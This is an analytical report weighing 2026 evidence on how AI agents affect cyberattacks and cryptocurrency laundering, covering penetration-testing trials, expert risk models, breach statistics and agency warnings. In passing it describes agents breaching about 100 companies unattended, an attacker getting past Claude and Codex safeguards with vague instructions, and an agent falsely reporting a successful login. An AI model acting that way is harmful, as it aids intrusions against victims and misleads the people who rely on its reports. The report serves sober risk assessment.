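The study's second-place result and its $18-an-hour cost belong to different versions of the AI agent, though summaries often mention them together. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as they did. The $18 version produced valid findings for less money, but they were less serious on average, and it reported nearly as many false ones. A company has to pay someone to check the false reports, whereas a thief may just try each reported weakness to see whether it works.

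The hourly costs also leave out supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they endangered the network. A criminal could run the agents unsupervised, at some risk of breaking something valuable or attracting attention.

In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server returned a routine success code. But the server had sent it back to the login page, and a person using a browser would have seen at once that the login had failed. Artex's agents made much the same mistake about stolen cryptocurrency.

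Working without a browser also had advantages. ARTEMIS exploited an old server that no professional got into, because their browsers refused to load its outdated page. ARTEMIS's worst failure was missing a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, which required operating a machine through its screen. It did find this weakness when given strong enough hints, so its main difficulty was recognising what to look for.

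GPT-5's performance depended heavily on the framework it ran in. It beat half of the professionals inside ARTEMIS, only two inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside a simpler research framework. On a benchmark of short puzzles, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 no clear advantage over the simpler framework, so the benefit seems to come from keeping track of long tasks.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests. The study also does not show whether ARTEMIS could have escaped notice, because the university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS's models are more than a year old, and AISI's Zero Energy results show that agents have improved greatly since, so a repeat today would probably favour agents more.

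### Estimates from expert judgement

Trials cannot measure how many more people will attempt an attack because AI makes it easier, or how much more damage they will do. SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate these effects with help from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates the expected annual loss with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

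The study expresses uplift as a ratio. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, so a rise from 2% to 6% is an uplift of 3. "Volume uplift" is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. The study also looked for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims, but found no clear sign of it for ransomware.

The model multiplies its four factors, so small disagreements about each one become large disagreements about total losses. An expert who thinks AI raises each factor by 20% would expect losses to roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), while one who thinks AI doubles each factor would expect a sixteenfold increase. Neither estimate of a single factor is obviously absurd, and public data on most of the factors is poor.

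SaferAI approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who assessed one of its nine risk models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts estimated chances of success much as the humans did, but their estimates of total risk could be less than a tenth of the human ones.

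Murray and colleagues found that AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models, most in amateur phishing. It seemed to reduce the risk in state espionage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled spies, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if nothing else changes. The effect of the narrower ranges is a by-product of the method, so the apparent reduction is weak evidence that AI reduces the risk from state espionage.

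SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and as a reminder that skill is only one of four factors. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that tests of ability reveal little about risk without evidence of whether attackers adopt the tools and what they gain from them.

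### Beginners or experienced attackers

AI may let unskilled people carry out attacks, or it may mainly speed up people who already could. The Gentlemen, a criminal group, are a good example of the second case. They run a ransomware service, in which a core group supplies the software and partners use it to attack companies and keep most of the ransom. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), the group named about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, the second most of any publicly visible ransomware service. In May, someone leaked part of its internal chats.

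The group's administrator wrote in the chats that he had built its control panel in three days with AI. He said AI speeds up development, but developers still need to understand what they are doing and be able to correct the code. KELA, another security company, interpreted the chats the same way. The administrator's warning is credible because he liked the tools and had no reason to play them down to his colleagues.

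The panel helps run the business rather than break into systems, and nobody knows how long he would have needed to build it without AI. The group had mostly ideas for harder jobs. Members discussed running their own model to sort stolen data, but one admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." Their success evidently rested on ordinary methods and experienced people. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a faster project, in which one developer used AI to write an 88,000-line attack framework in under a week. A person could not type nearly that much code in that time, so the project is evidence that AI speeds up the work, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could have built.

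Other evidence supports the view that AI helps unskilled attackers. Zorz, in *Low-skilled attacker used Claude and Codex AI agents to breach 14 companies*, describes findings by the research group OALABS about an attacker who gave agents vague instructions and got past most of their safeguards. Without the number of attempts or a comparison with ordinary tools, the case cannot show how much of the attacker's success was due to AI.

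Reports on a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, differ on whether AI agents helped weaker or stronger teams more. In the contest, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one puzzle, compared with 46% of the others, and that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams did worse.

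The two articles emphasise different measures, and a team can improve on one without improving much on the other. The contest cannot establish how much AI helps, because teams chose whether to use it and those that did may already have been better prepared. A team's rank is not an independent measure of its preparation, because it partly reflects how much AI helped.

Beginners can gain the most from AI and still be less dangerous than experts. If, to use invented numbers, AI raised a beginner's chance of success from 0% to 40% and an expert's from 50% to 70%, the beginner would gain twice as much, but the expert would still succeed far more often. If beginners greatly outnumber experts, though, they could account for most of the additional attacks.

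For most of 2025, the evidence fitted the view that AI mainly helped capable people, since RAND's participants almost never completed the harder attack chains, even with chatbots. The agents of 2026 weaken that view, at least for known flaws in undefended systems. Skill still matters in choosing where to look, as Yu and colleagues' participants showed, and in making money from an attack. JadePuffer's apparently unskilled operator did real damage but probably could not have given a decryption key to a victim who paid.

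## Counts of attacks, and what criminals say on their forums

AI can help attackers without increasing crime. Criminals may not adopt it, defenders may improve just as fast, or the same people may commit the same crimes with less effort. Only counts of attacks over time can show whether the total has changed. Each count covers only some victims or methods, and the counts rarely show whether the attacker used an agent.

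### Flaws that attackers exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The yearly totals were 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*.

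If zero-days appeared independently at an average rate of 11 a month, the chance of 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2%. But an attacker may use several in one operation, so they tend to cluster, and August attracted attention because its count was high. The earlier rise to 11 a month is better evidence of a real change, because it lasted for months and exceeds even the 2023 average of 8.3. The count also depends on how hard defenders look, and Google acknowledges that its figures may change as past incidents are discovered.

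Google also counted 141 exploited flaws of all kinds from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes the rise to attackers rapidly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

Google's zero-day figures don't fit this explanation very well. If 11 a month was the average from January to July, the total through August was about 99 zero-days, or 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. In 2025 the share was 71% (90 of 127). Zero-days therefore seem to have increased about as fast as other exploited flaws, unless the two counts use different rules.

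Defenders' use of AI, as well as attackers', may have contributed to these increases. Disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June* (2026) reports that Google, with help from internal AI tools, fixed 1,072 security flaws in the two versions of its Chrome browser released in June. Google had fixed 1,036 in the previous 23 versions, over two years.

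Attackers can also use the flaws that defenders' AI finds. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that a security firm's AI agent found on its own. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. The agent's discovery contributed to those attacks even if none of the six groups used AI. In an article by The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted a "patch wave", in which organisations would have to install fixes for many newly discovered flaws at once.

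Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. Between January and late September 2026, the public catalogue of flaws gained more than 67,000 entries, several hundred for each one that Google counted as exploited. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (3 November 2026) that British officials had also seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries.

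Both of Google's series count a flaw once, however many organisations attackers use it against. They also leave out break-ins with stolen passwords and new attacks that use flaws counted years ago. Artex mostly exploits old flaws, so its use could grow a great deal with little effect on either series.

### Breach reports in Japan

In Japan, businesses must report certain leaks of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026) breaks down the reports by month and by number of people affected. The daily rates below are calculated from its figures.

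| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

There were 2,094 reports of compromised personal data in Japan from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate in early October was five times September's and more than nine times April's. The figures exclude public bodies, as well as most financial and telecommunications companies, which report through other authorities.

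Some of the October increase could come from more cautious reporting. Companies must also report suspected leaks, and a run of breaches in the news may have made them quicker to suspect one. The share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown rose from 3% in April to 24% in October, as one would expect if companies were reporting sooner and on weaker evidence. Even without those reports, the daily rate in October was about seven times April's.

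Very large leaks are a better test, because a company that knew it had lost a million people's data would probably have reported it in April too. There were 22 reports of such leaks in 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Better reporting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase.

Double counting is a more serious problem. When a company gives its customers' data to a contractor and the contractor is breached, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

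The same article cites a survey by the MM Research Institute, which found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services for businesses until the summer. The number began to rise sharply in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. Attacks on suppliers were therefore already increasing when the 830 reports came in, and those reports may stem from far fewer than 830 separate intrusions.

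Sources differ on how large a role AI played in the attacks. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of them as powered by AI tools. In late October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI to research and breach targets only a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* ("Similar cyberattacks may continue", 2026). In November it warned businesses that inadequate basic security appeared to have caused several of the breaches, and also noted attackers' misuse of AI, as ITmedia reports in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起* ("Government warns businesses after a series of data leaks", 2026).

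The attackers' behaviour must have changed to cause the sudden increase, because the same companies' security was presumably just as poor in April. Agents are a plausible reason, since they make it easy to look for neglected weaknesses at thousands of companies, and Trend Micro found an AI-driven attacker testing at least 16 organisations in Japan that October. But a few groups focusing on Japan, or on the suppliers that hold many companies' data, would also produce a jump.

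The spread of Artex only partly matches the timing of the reports. Reports had been rising since June, before its release in July, and 90% of the exposed consoles that Intezer counted first appeared after 8 October, when half of the 16-day period was over. Many of the breaches reported in that period must have happened before most copies of Artex were running. Earlier Artex users, or users of other frameworks, could still have been responsible.

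Reports also increased in South Korea. By late November 2026, the country had received more than twice as many reports of personal-data leaks as in all of 2025, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo's *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* ("Reports of personal-data leaks this year exceed twice last year's", 2026). This makes it less likely that Japan's increase had a purely local cause, such as a change in reporting habits.

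### Cryptocurrency thefts and ransom payments

Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to count than most intrusions because the stolen coins move on a public ledger. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), by TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, recorded 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Exploits of flawed code account for much of the increase. TRM argues that language models helped, because smart contract code is public and a model can search it for known kinds of flaws.

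That explanation is plausible, given how well agents did in the tests on copied blockchains, but TRM did not determine how many of the 201 thieves used AI. The number of hacks also depends on how many flawed contracts exist, how much money they hold, and the size of the smallest theft TRM counts.

Eight hacks, about 4% of the incidents, accounted for roughly 75% of the losses. TRM attributes about $600 million, or 61% of the total stolen, to North Korea, nearly all of it from two operations in April. Both operations relied on deceiving people rather than on new technical exploits, and TRM found no evidence that AI had produced the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts.

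These figures imply total losses of just under $1 billion for the half-year. The amount stolen fell even though the number of hacks more than doubled, because a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 had taken about $1.5 billion. If AI caused the increase in hacks, it mostly added small thefts. The 193 or so hacks outside the top 4% took an average of about $1.3 million each. A loss that size is serious for a small project but barely affects the total.

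The number of ransomware groups also grew faster than their income. According to TRM, the number of active groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, while total ransom payments were flat or slightly down. The average group's income must therefore have fallen by at least about 17% (1 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.83).

TRM suggests that AI tools may have made it easier to start a ransomware group. But groups also split and change their names, sometimes to escape the police, which raises the number of groups without adding any criminals. Total payments depend on the number of victims, the share who pay and the amount each pays, so attacks could increase while payments stay flat if more victims have good backups or refuse to pay. The total also leaves out payments to addresses that nobody has linked to ransomware.

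The more basic problem is that the payment figures end in 2025, when criminals had only begun to use agents. JadePuffer's attack came in mid-2026. Flat payments in 2025 are evidence that chatbots and early coding agents had not made ransomware more profitable, but the figures can't show the effect of the agents of late 2026.

### What the British and American agencies reported

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agent frameworks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency named Artex as the framework getting the most attention and also named five others.

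According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. It still described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people without such tools, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

The claim about learning from failures overstates how well some agents learn, such as those in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. But agents don't need to learn much if they can keep trying.

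The November post is consistent with the officials' statement three weeks earlier that exploitation had not risen to match the number of flaws discovered. That statement concerned newly discovered flaws, while the attacks in the post exploited familiar weaknesses. Together they suggest that the autumn's attacks in Britain came mainly from attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses more thoroughly, rather than from the thousands of flaws that AI had recently uncovered.

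The NCSC did not publish the number of attacks behind the "marked rise". It hears about incidents that victims report or its staff discover, and after months of publicity about Artex, investigators are more likely to look for signs of an agent. Part of the rise may therefore come from better identification of attacks that use agents. The agency's investigators know far more about the individual cases than outsiders do, so their judgement deserves weight, but nobody else can check the size of the increase.

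The FBI makes a similar assessment in its announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The announcement describes AI-enabled campaigns "since at least October" against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and calls Artex one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

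Such attacks began before October. The FBI's November alert about Artex dated attackers' use of the framework to August. The December announcement gives no total, and Skinner reports only that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's signs of an agent include fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials. As with JadePuffer, these signs don't rule out close human direction.

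The NCSC was using stronger language by December. At the beginning of the month it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026), which describes what AI can do rather than how often criminals use it. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considered AI unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

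### Many attackers or a few busy ones

The number of attacks can rise without more attackers. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September. The agents got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, and the hacker did no further work after starting them. The models cost about $5,000 in total.

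One hundred breaches in Japan would have been 60% of all the reports filed in April. A handful of people like this could therefore account for a visible part of a national increase, even if most criminals had never used an agent. The agents would still be responsible for the extra attacks, but the number of attacks would be a very misleading measure of how many criminals had adopted them.

The distinction also affects what the police can do. If a few operators cause most of the increase, a few arrests could reverse much of it. If thousands of people are each carrying out a few more attacks, arrests will have little effect, and organisations will have to rely on better security.

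The campaign cost about $50 per breach and succeeded against about 8% of its targets. Each success in AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, though taking over a whole company network is usually a much bigger achievement than getting into a website. The low cost per breach makes it plausible that agents increased the number of break-ins, but it doesn't show that the hacker earned back the $5,000.

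Counting mentions of AI can also overstate how much criminals use it. TRM found that references to AI in reports of cryptocurrency scams had grown about 25-fold since 2022, while reports in which AI was part of the scam had grown about 13-fold. Much of the difference came from victims who mentioned AI because they had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to look into the scam.

TRM's index of AI adoption rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. It combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced the use is. The score can therefore rise without any increase in the number of crimes, for example when criminals replace a human translator with a model.

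Conversely, investigators miss AI use that leaves no trace. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, the 88,000-line attack framework that one developer built with AI. The researchers first thought a coordinated team had written it, and learned otherwise only because the developer had left internal planning files exposed. The finished program showed no sign of AI, so a count based on such programs would not have recorded any AI use.

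The evidence is fairly strong that agents increased the number of attacks in autumn 2026. The very large leaks in Japan are hard to explain by reporting habits, the NCSC saw a rise in the same months, and at least one operator is known to have used agents to breach about 100 companies. How much of the increase was due to agents is unknown, because the Japanese figures don't include the attackers' methods and the NCSC published no numbers.

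### What criminals say to one another

Criminals discuss their tools on online forums, where they also buy and sell. Researchers who read these forums can learn about people who tried AI and gave up, and so never appear in a list of attacks.

According to Check Point Research, most forum users in early 2026 treated AI like a search engine, asking a model for malware or an exploit in a single request and getting unsophisticated results. VoidLink's developer instead wrote detailed specifications first, had an agent build the program in stages, and reviewed and tested each stage. Expertise and method explained the difference more than access to a better model did, since the developer used a commercial coding product that anybody could buy.

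Many forum users wanted to run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid bans and monitoring, but struggled to make them useful. Estimates of the cost ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. One seller of hacking tools, who had reason to advertise a working model, concluded that local models were "more of a burden than something productive". That judgement is now out of date, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's tests.

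Other criminals distrust AI. TRM describes buyers on drug markets warning each other about sites that look AI-generated, which they take as a sign of poor security. Some also complained about a seller whose AI-made photos did not match the drugs that arrived. Forum posts may therefore misrepresent how much criminals use AI, because sellers whose customers dislike AI have a reason to hide their use of it, and sellers of hacking tools may exaggerate theirs to attract buyers.

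Check Point Research supports its account with selected posts and screenshots, not a systematic sample, so its description of what most users do is an informed impression. It acknowledges that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. Forums therefore overrepresent beginners and talkative people, which would make criminals' use of AI look less advanced than it is. The leaked chats of the ransomware group The Gentlemen partly fill this gap, because they were private and came from experienced criminals. However, they predate the autumn's frameworks.

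### Decoys and prosecutions

Decoys, such as Tracebit's canaries, can reveal attacks that ordinary victims would never notice or report. They can also help identify an agent, as planted text did in JadePuffer's case.

A fixed set of decoys, left in place for years, could show what share of intruders are agents and how that share changes. It would track the trend much better than breach reports do, because the method would stay the same. However, JadePuffer is only one attacker, and Tracebit itself ran Artex against its decoys, so neither result gives a rate. Decoys also attract mainly attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately, so they may miss a group that has chosen a particular bank.

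Prosecutions could provide the strongest evidence about individual cases, because police can seize the operator's computer, with the instructions to the agent and the session records, and a defendant can challenge the claim that an agent did the work. But Skinner reports that the FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December warning and did not identify those responsible. CrowdStrike's suspect in the South Korean bank breaches is also unconfirmed.

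Court cases also lag years behind the crimes. In September 2026, The Record reported a two-year prison sentence for an operator of Ryuk, ransomware that first appeared in 2018. If cases involving agents take as long, courts will not establish much about the attacks of autumn 2026 until the 2030s. Even then, the defendants will only be criminals the police could identify and reach, which excludes most of those protected by a friendly government and probably many of the most careful ones.

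## Blockchain tracing and official reports on money laundering by AI

Much cryptocurrency laundering takes place on a public ledger that anyone can read years later. Investigators therefore have a fuller record of the laundering than of most intrusions, but they cannot tell from that record whether a person, a script or an AI agent made a transfer.

### What a public ledger shows

A blockchain records the amount, time and addresses of each transfer, but no names. Investigators link addresses to people by working out which addresses probably belong to the same owner and finding where money reaches an exchange that knows who its customers are.

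Whoever sends money from an address must sign the transfer with the wallet's key. The signature looks the same whether a person pressed a button, a script ran on a timer or an AI agent used a tool. Rapid transfers do not show that an agent was involved either, since scripts also move money quickly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of launderers use AI agents. Of these, 90% move money in rapid, intricate patterns, as do 60% of other launderers, because many of them use scripts. An investigator who sees such a pattern should estimate about a 1.5% chance that the launderer uses an agent, up from 1%. The pattern would be strong evidence of an agent only if scripts rarely produced it.

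According to TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, investigators need to establish who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent, who benefited, and whether the operator acted deliberately or carelessly. Blockchain records can help show who controlled the wallet and who benefited. Finding out who configured the agent requires evidence from outside the blockchain, such as server logs or cloud account records, which investigators may never get.

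In ordinary laundering cases, too, federal investigators and prosecutors need much more than the blockchain ledger to trace or disrupt crime, according to *National Security Advisory*, a compilation by Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff that argues for stricter cryptocurrency rules.

### What an agent could add

The table compares five common laundering tasks. A launderer does not need all of them.

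| Task | What ordinary software already does | What an agent might add | What published cases show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating wallets | Generates any number of addresses | Creates them as the need arises | Lawful agents with wallets |
| Splitting a sum | Divides it by a fixed rule | Adjusts the division as conditions change | Rapid splitting, without proof of an agent |
| Exchanging currencies | Swaps coins and moves value between blockchains | Chooses among the available options | Lawful trading agents, and illicit swaps without proof of an agent |
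| Mixing | Pools and redistributes funds, since a mixer can itself be a program | Decides whether and when to use a mixer | Criminals using ordinary mixers |
| Cash-out | Edits documents and fills in forms | Manages accounts and responds to identity checks | AI-made identities and deepfakes |

The first four tasks are mostly predictable. A program can look up the cost of a transfer and then check on the ledger whether it went through, so an agent's ability to handle surprises is less useful here. Using an agent also adds a new risk. If it misreads a result, as Artex's agents did, it may lose the money it is supposed to launder, because blockchain transfers are generally irreversible.

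Software that can process language and produce convincing images can help launderers most during cash-out, when they deal with banks and exchanges that ask questions, refuse customers and freeze accounts.

### Early claims about laundering agents

In early 2026, TRM Labs argued that AI agents could disperse stolen funds in seconds, leaving less time to freeze them. TRM sells tracing tools, so it knows the subject well but also profits from concern about it.

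Almost everything in TRM Labs' article about laundering agents is conditional. A hijacked wallet manager "could" split funds before its owner noticed, and criminals "can" design agents for laundering. The article's main example of a real theft is the 2025 attack on the exchange Bybit, where the speed of the transfers affected how much investigators could recover. TRM Labs does not say that an agent made those transfers, and it acknowledges that scripts without advanced machine learning already speed up laundering.

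The Bybit case suggests that experienced thieves do not need AI agents. According to Warren's compilation, only 3.8% of the stolen funds had been recovered by June 2025, so an ideal laundering agent could have kept at most that 3.8% from investigators. Agents might make more difference to a thief without North Korea's experience or contacts.

Smurfing means splitting a large sum into many small ones so that none attracts attention. In *Agentic Smurfing*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Alexe (2026) writes that AI agents can do this automatically across several blockchains. The article examines what Alexe calls the adoption of this method by the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Central Asia and by fundraising networks linked to Hamas.

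The article provides evidence that these groups raise money in cryptocurrency and move it in ways that are hard to follow, but it does not trace any transfer to an agent. Its evidence that the Islamic State branch uses AI concerns propaganda, such as synthetic voices and altered images, not how the group moves money. Alexe first writes that agents *can* split donations and that these groups *can* exploit this, but later refers to "agentic smurfing by groups such as ISKP" as something that already happens.

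Some details don't fit the theory well. The transfers that Alexe attributes to the Islamic State branch vary widely in size, whereas smurfing should produce mostly small ones. Alexe also suggests that some groups turned to automation after the authorities shut down the remaining major mixers in December 2025. But Warren's compilation reports that suspected North Korean hackers used a mixer to help finance a $285 million theft in April 2026, so at least one well-known mixer was apparently still useful.

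Alexe acknowledges that lawful automated trading produces many small transactions that look much like laundering. If investigators struggle to tell the two apart, it must be even harder to tell an agent's laundering from a script's. Agentic smurfing is therefore plausible but undemonstrated, at least in this article.

### What TRM found in August

In its August index of AI in cryptocurrency crime, TRM Labs wrote that it had "not yet observed AI inside the on-chain laundering step" of a ransomware operation, meaning the step that takes place on the blockchain itself rather than through banks and exchanges. TRM had seen ransomware criminals use AI for everything from choosing targets to negotiating with victims. The finding about laundering fits poorly with TRM's earlier article.

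The findings were similar for other crimes. The laundering of cryptocurrency stolen by hackers had changed much less than the thefts, and TRM had no evidence of AI being used to launder or cash out drug money.

It attributes this to on-chain laundering already being highly automated. Services that swap coins, move value between blockchains and mix funds work without AI, so a new AI tool adds little. The bottleneck is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, where criminals have to get past identity checks and rely on people who lend their accounts.

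A hypothetical example shows how much the slowest step matters. Suppose moving funds on the blockchain takes two hours and cashing them out takes ten days. An agent that cuts the two hours to one minute saves the launderer less than 1% of the total time. A forged identity that halves the cash-out time saves about half of the total.

This example leaves out one advantage of speed. In the first hours after a theft, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer may still be able to freeze the funds, so saving two hours then can help the thief more than saving two days later. TRM's earlier article was right about that, but a fast script gives the thief the same advantage.

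The earlier article also called layering "traditionally the most operationally intensive stage" of laundering, which seems to conflict with the view that layering needs little further automation. The two claims can both be true if the first is about laundering through banks and companies, where people had to open accounts and visit branches, and the second is about cryptocurrency.

TRM could have missed laundering agents, because it could not identify them from the ledger alone. Its finding therefore depends on other sources, such as criminals' forums and advertisements. TRM found AI-made identity documents on sale there, and sellers of laundering agents would presumably advertise in the same places if they had many customers. But a group that built an agent for its own use would have no reason to advertise it.

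The finding is more credible because it does not help TRM's business. TRM's AI tools for tracing money would be easier to sell if criminals were using AI to launder it. The earlier article ends by advising that financial crime involving AI requires AI-enabled monitoring and response, which TRM sells.

In some of the best-known cases, agents had also earned little money to launder. JadePuffer's ransomware gave its victim no reliable way to pay, and the Artex campaign with 292 goals earned nothing. If agents steal more, launderers may have more work, but they would not need to use agents to do it.

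### How the index works

The index covers scams, hacks, ransomware and drug markets, and laundering and cash-out are only two of the five stages of a crime that it considers. A crime can therefore have a high score because criminals use AI to find and deceive victims, even if they launder the proceeds without AI.

TRM combines its own blockchain data with published evidence, and its specialists estimate AI use when they cannot measure it directly. This is reasonable for a subject with so little data, but it means that the rise in the index since 2024 partly reflects their judgement. TRM's headline that adoption "surges 40% year on year" refers to this index.

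TRM counts a capability in a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This keeps today's knowledge of AI from inflating the scores for earlier years. However, researchers published far more about criminal AI in 2026 than in 2024, so a use that existed in both years is more likely to be counted in 2026.

### Forged identities at the cash-out stage

Banks and exchanges ask new customers for an identity document and often for a live picture or video, which they compare with the photograph on the document. This second step, called a liveness check, is meant to show that the applicant is a real person who is present. Criminals now use AI to try to get past both steps.

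TRM Labs has seen sellers offer complete sets of false documents, including passports, proofs of address and letters supposedly from lawyers or accountants. Others sell software that replaces the user's face and voice during a video check. One seller charged about $500 for a face model. Criminals use these products to open accounts and to pass a new check after an exchange freezes suspicious funds.

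The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2024), analysed the suspicious activity reports that banks and other institutions must file. It found that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made with AI, and had used those accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, such as online scams and the use of stolen credit cards.

In many cases, the institution recognised the forgery only when it reviewed the documents again. Accounts caught on a second review have usually passed the first, so the reports show that at least some forgeries worked. Some photographs matched images in online galleries of AI-generated faces. The reports leave out forgeries that nobody noticed, but may include real customers whose documents merely looked odd.

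*Horizon Scan*, a 2025 report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a case from an unnamed country in which fraudsters used a fake news broadcast to promote shares in a fraudulent company. Investigators traced the proceeds to cryptocurrency wallets, and the fraudsters had used deepfakes to pass the wallets' identity checks. Amazon's investigation of Artex users in autumn 2026, described earlier, also found a campaign that used live deepfakes against exchanges' identity checks.

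These cases document people using AI to help launder money, but they don't document an AI agent doing the laundering. A person can make a false passport with an image generator, upload it, and then do everything else by hand, including deciding where the money goes.

The cases also do not show how much AI improves on older methods, since criminals forged and stole identity papers long before AI could make them. Measuring this would require the success rates of AI-made and older forgeries, including those that banks never caught. The low prices suggest that AI has at least made attempts cheaper, and a launderer who needs many accounts can tolerate many rejections.

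Launderers also still depend on people. FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025, that linked about $12.7 billion in financial activity to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. It describes professional launderers who set up accounts and shell companies, and networks of money mules who move criminal money through their own accounts. Mules can pass identity checks using their own faces and passports.

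Human organisations can move large sums this way. FATF (2026) describes a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 for fraudsters and North Korean hackers. An operation that controls its own financial companies has less need to get around other companies' identity checks.

### What the official warnings are based on

FATF has warned about laundering by agents more explicitly than most official bodies. Its *Horizon Scan* describes fully automated laundering operations in which agents, with little human oversight, look for weak points and react to banks' controls. It lists these operations under "potential risks", a category it calls "known-unknowns".

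The same document presents four scenarios in which criminals use AI for laundering. In one, a professional launderer's AI agents make purchases and small transfers. In another, agents recruit and manage people who lend their bank accounts. FATF says that several scenarios come from real cases but does not say which ones, or which details are real. Part of one scenario, for example, could come from a real case in which criminals used AI to make false invoices but no agent moved any money.

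FATF used stronger language in its July 2026 announcement, saying that the misuse of AI across fraud, hacking and laundering is "growing at scale". The examples it highlighted are deepfakes, synthetic identities and fake recruitment, all of which involve deceiving people.

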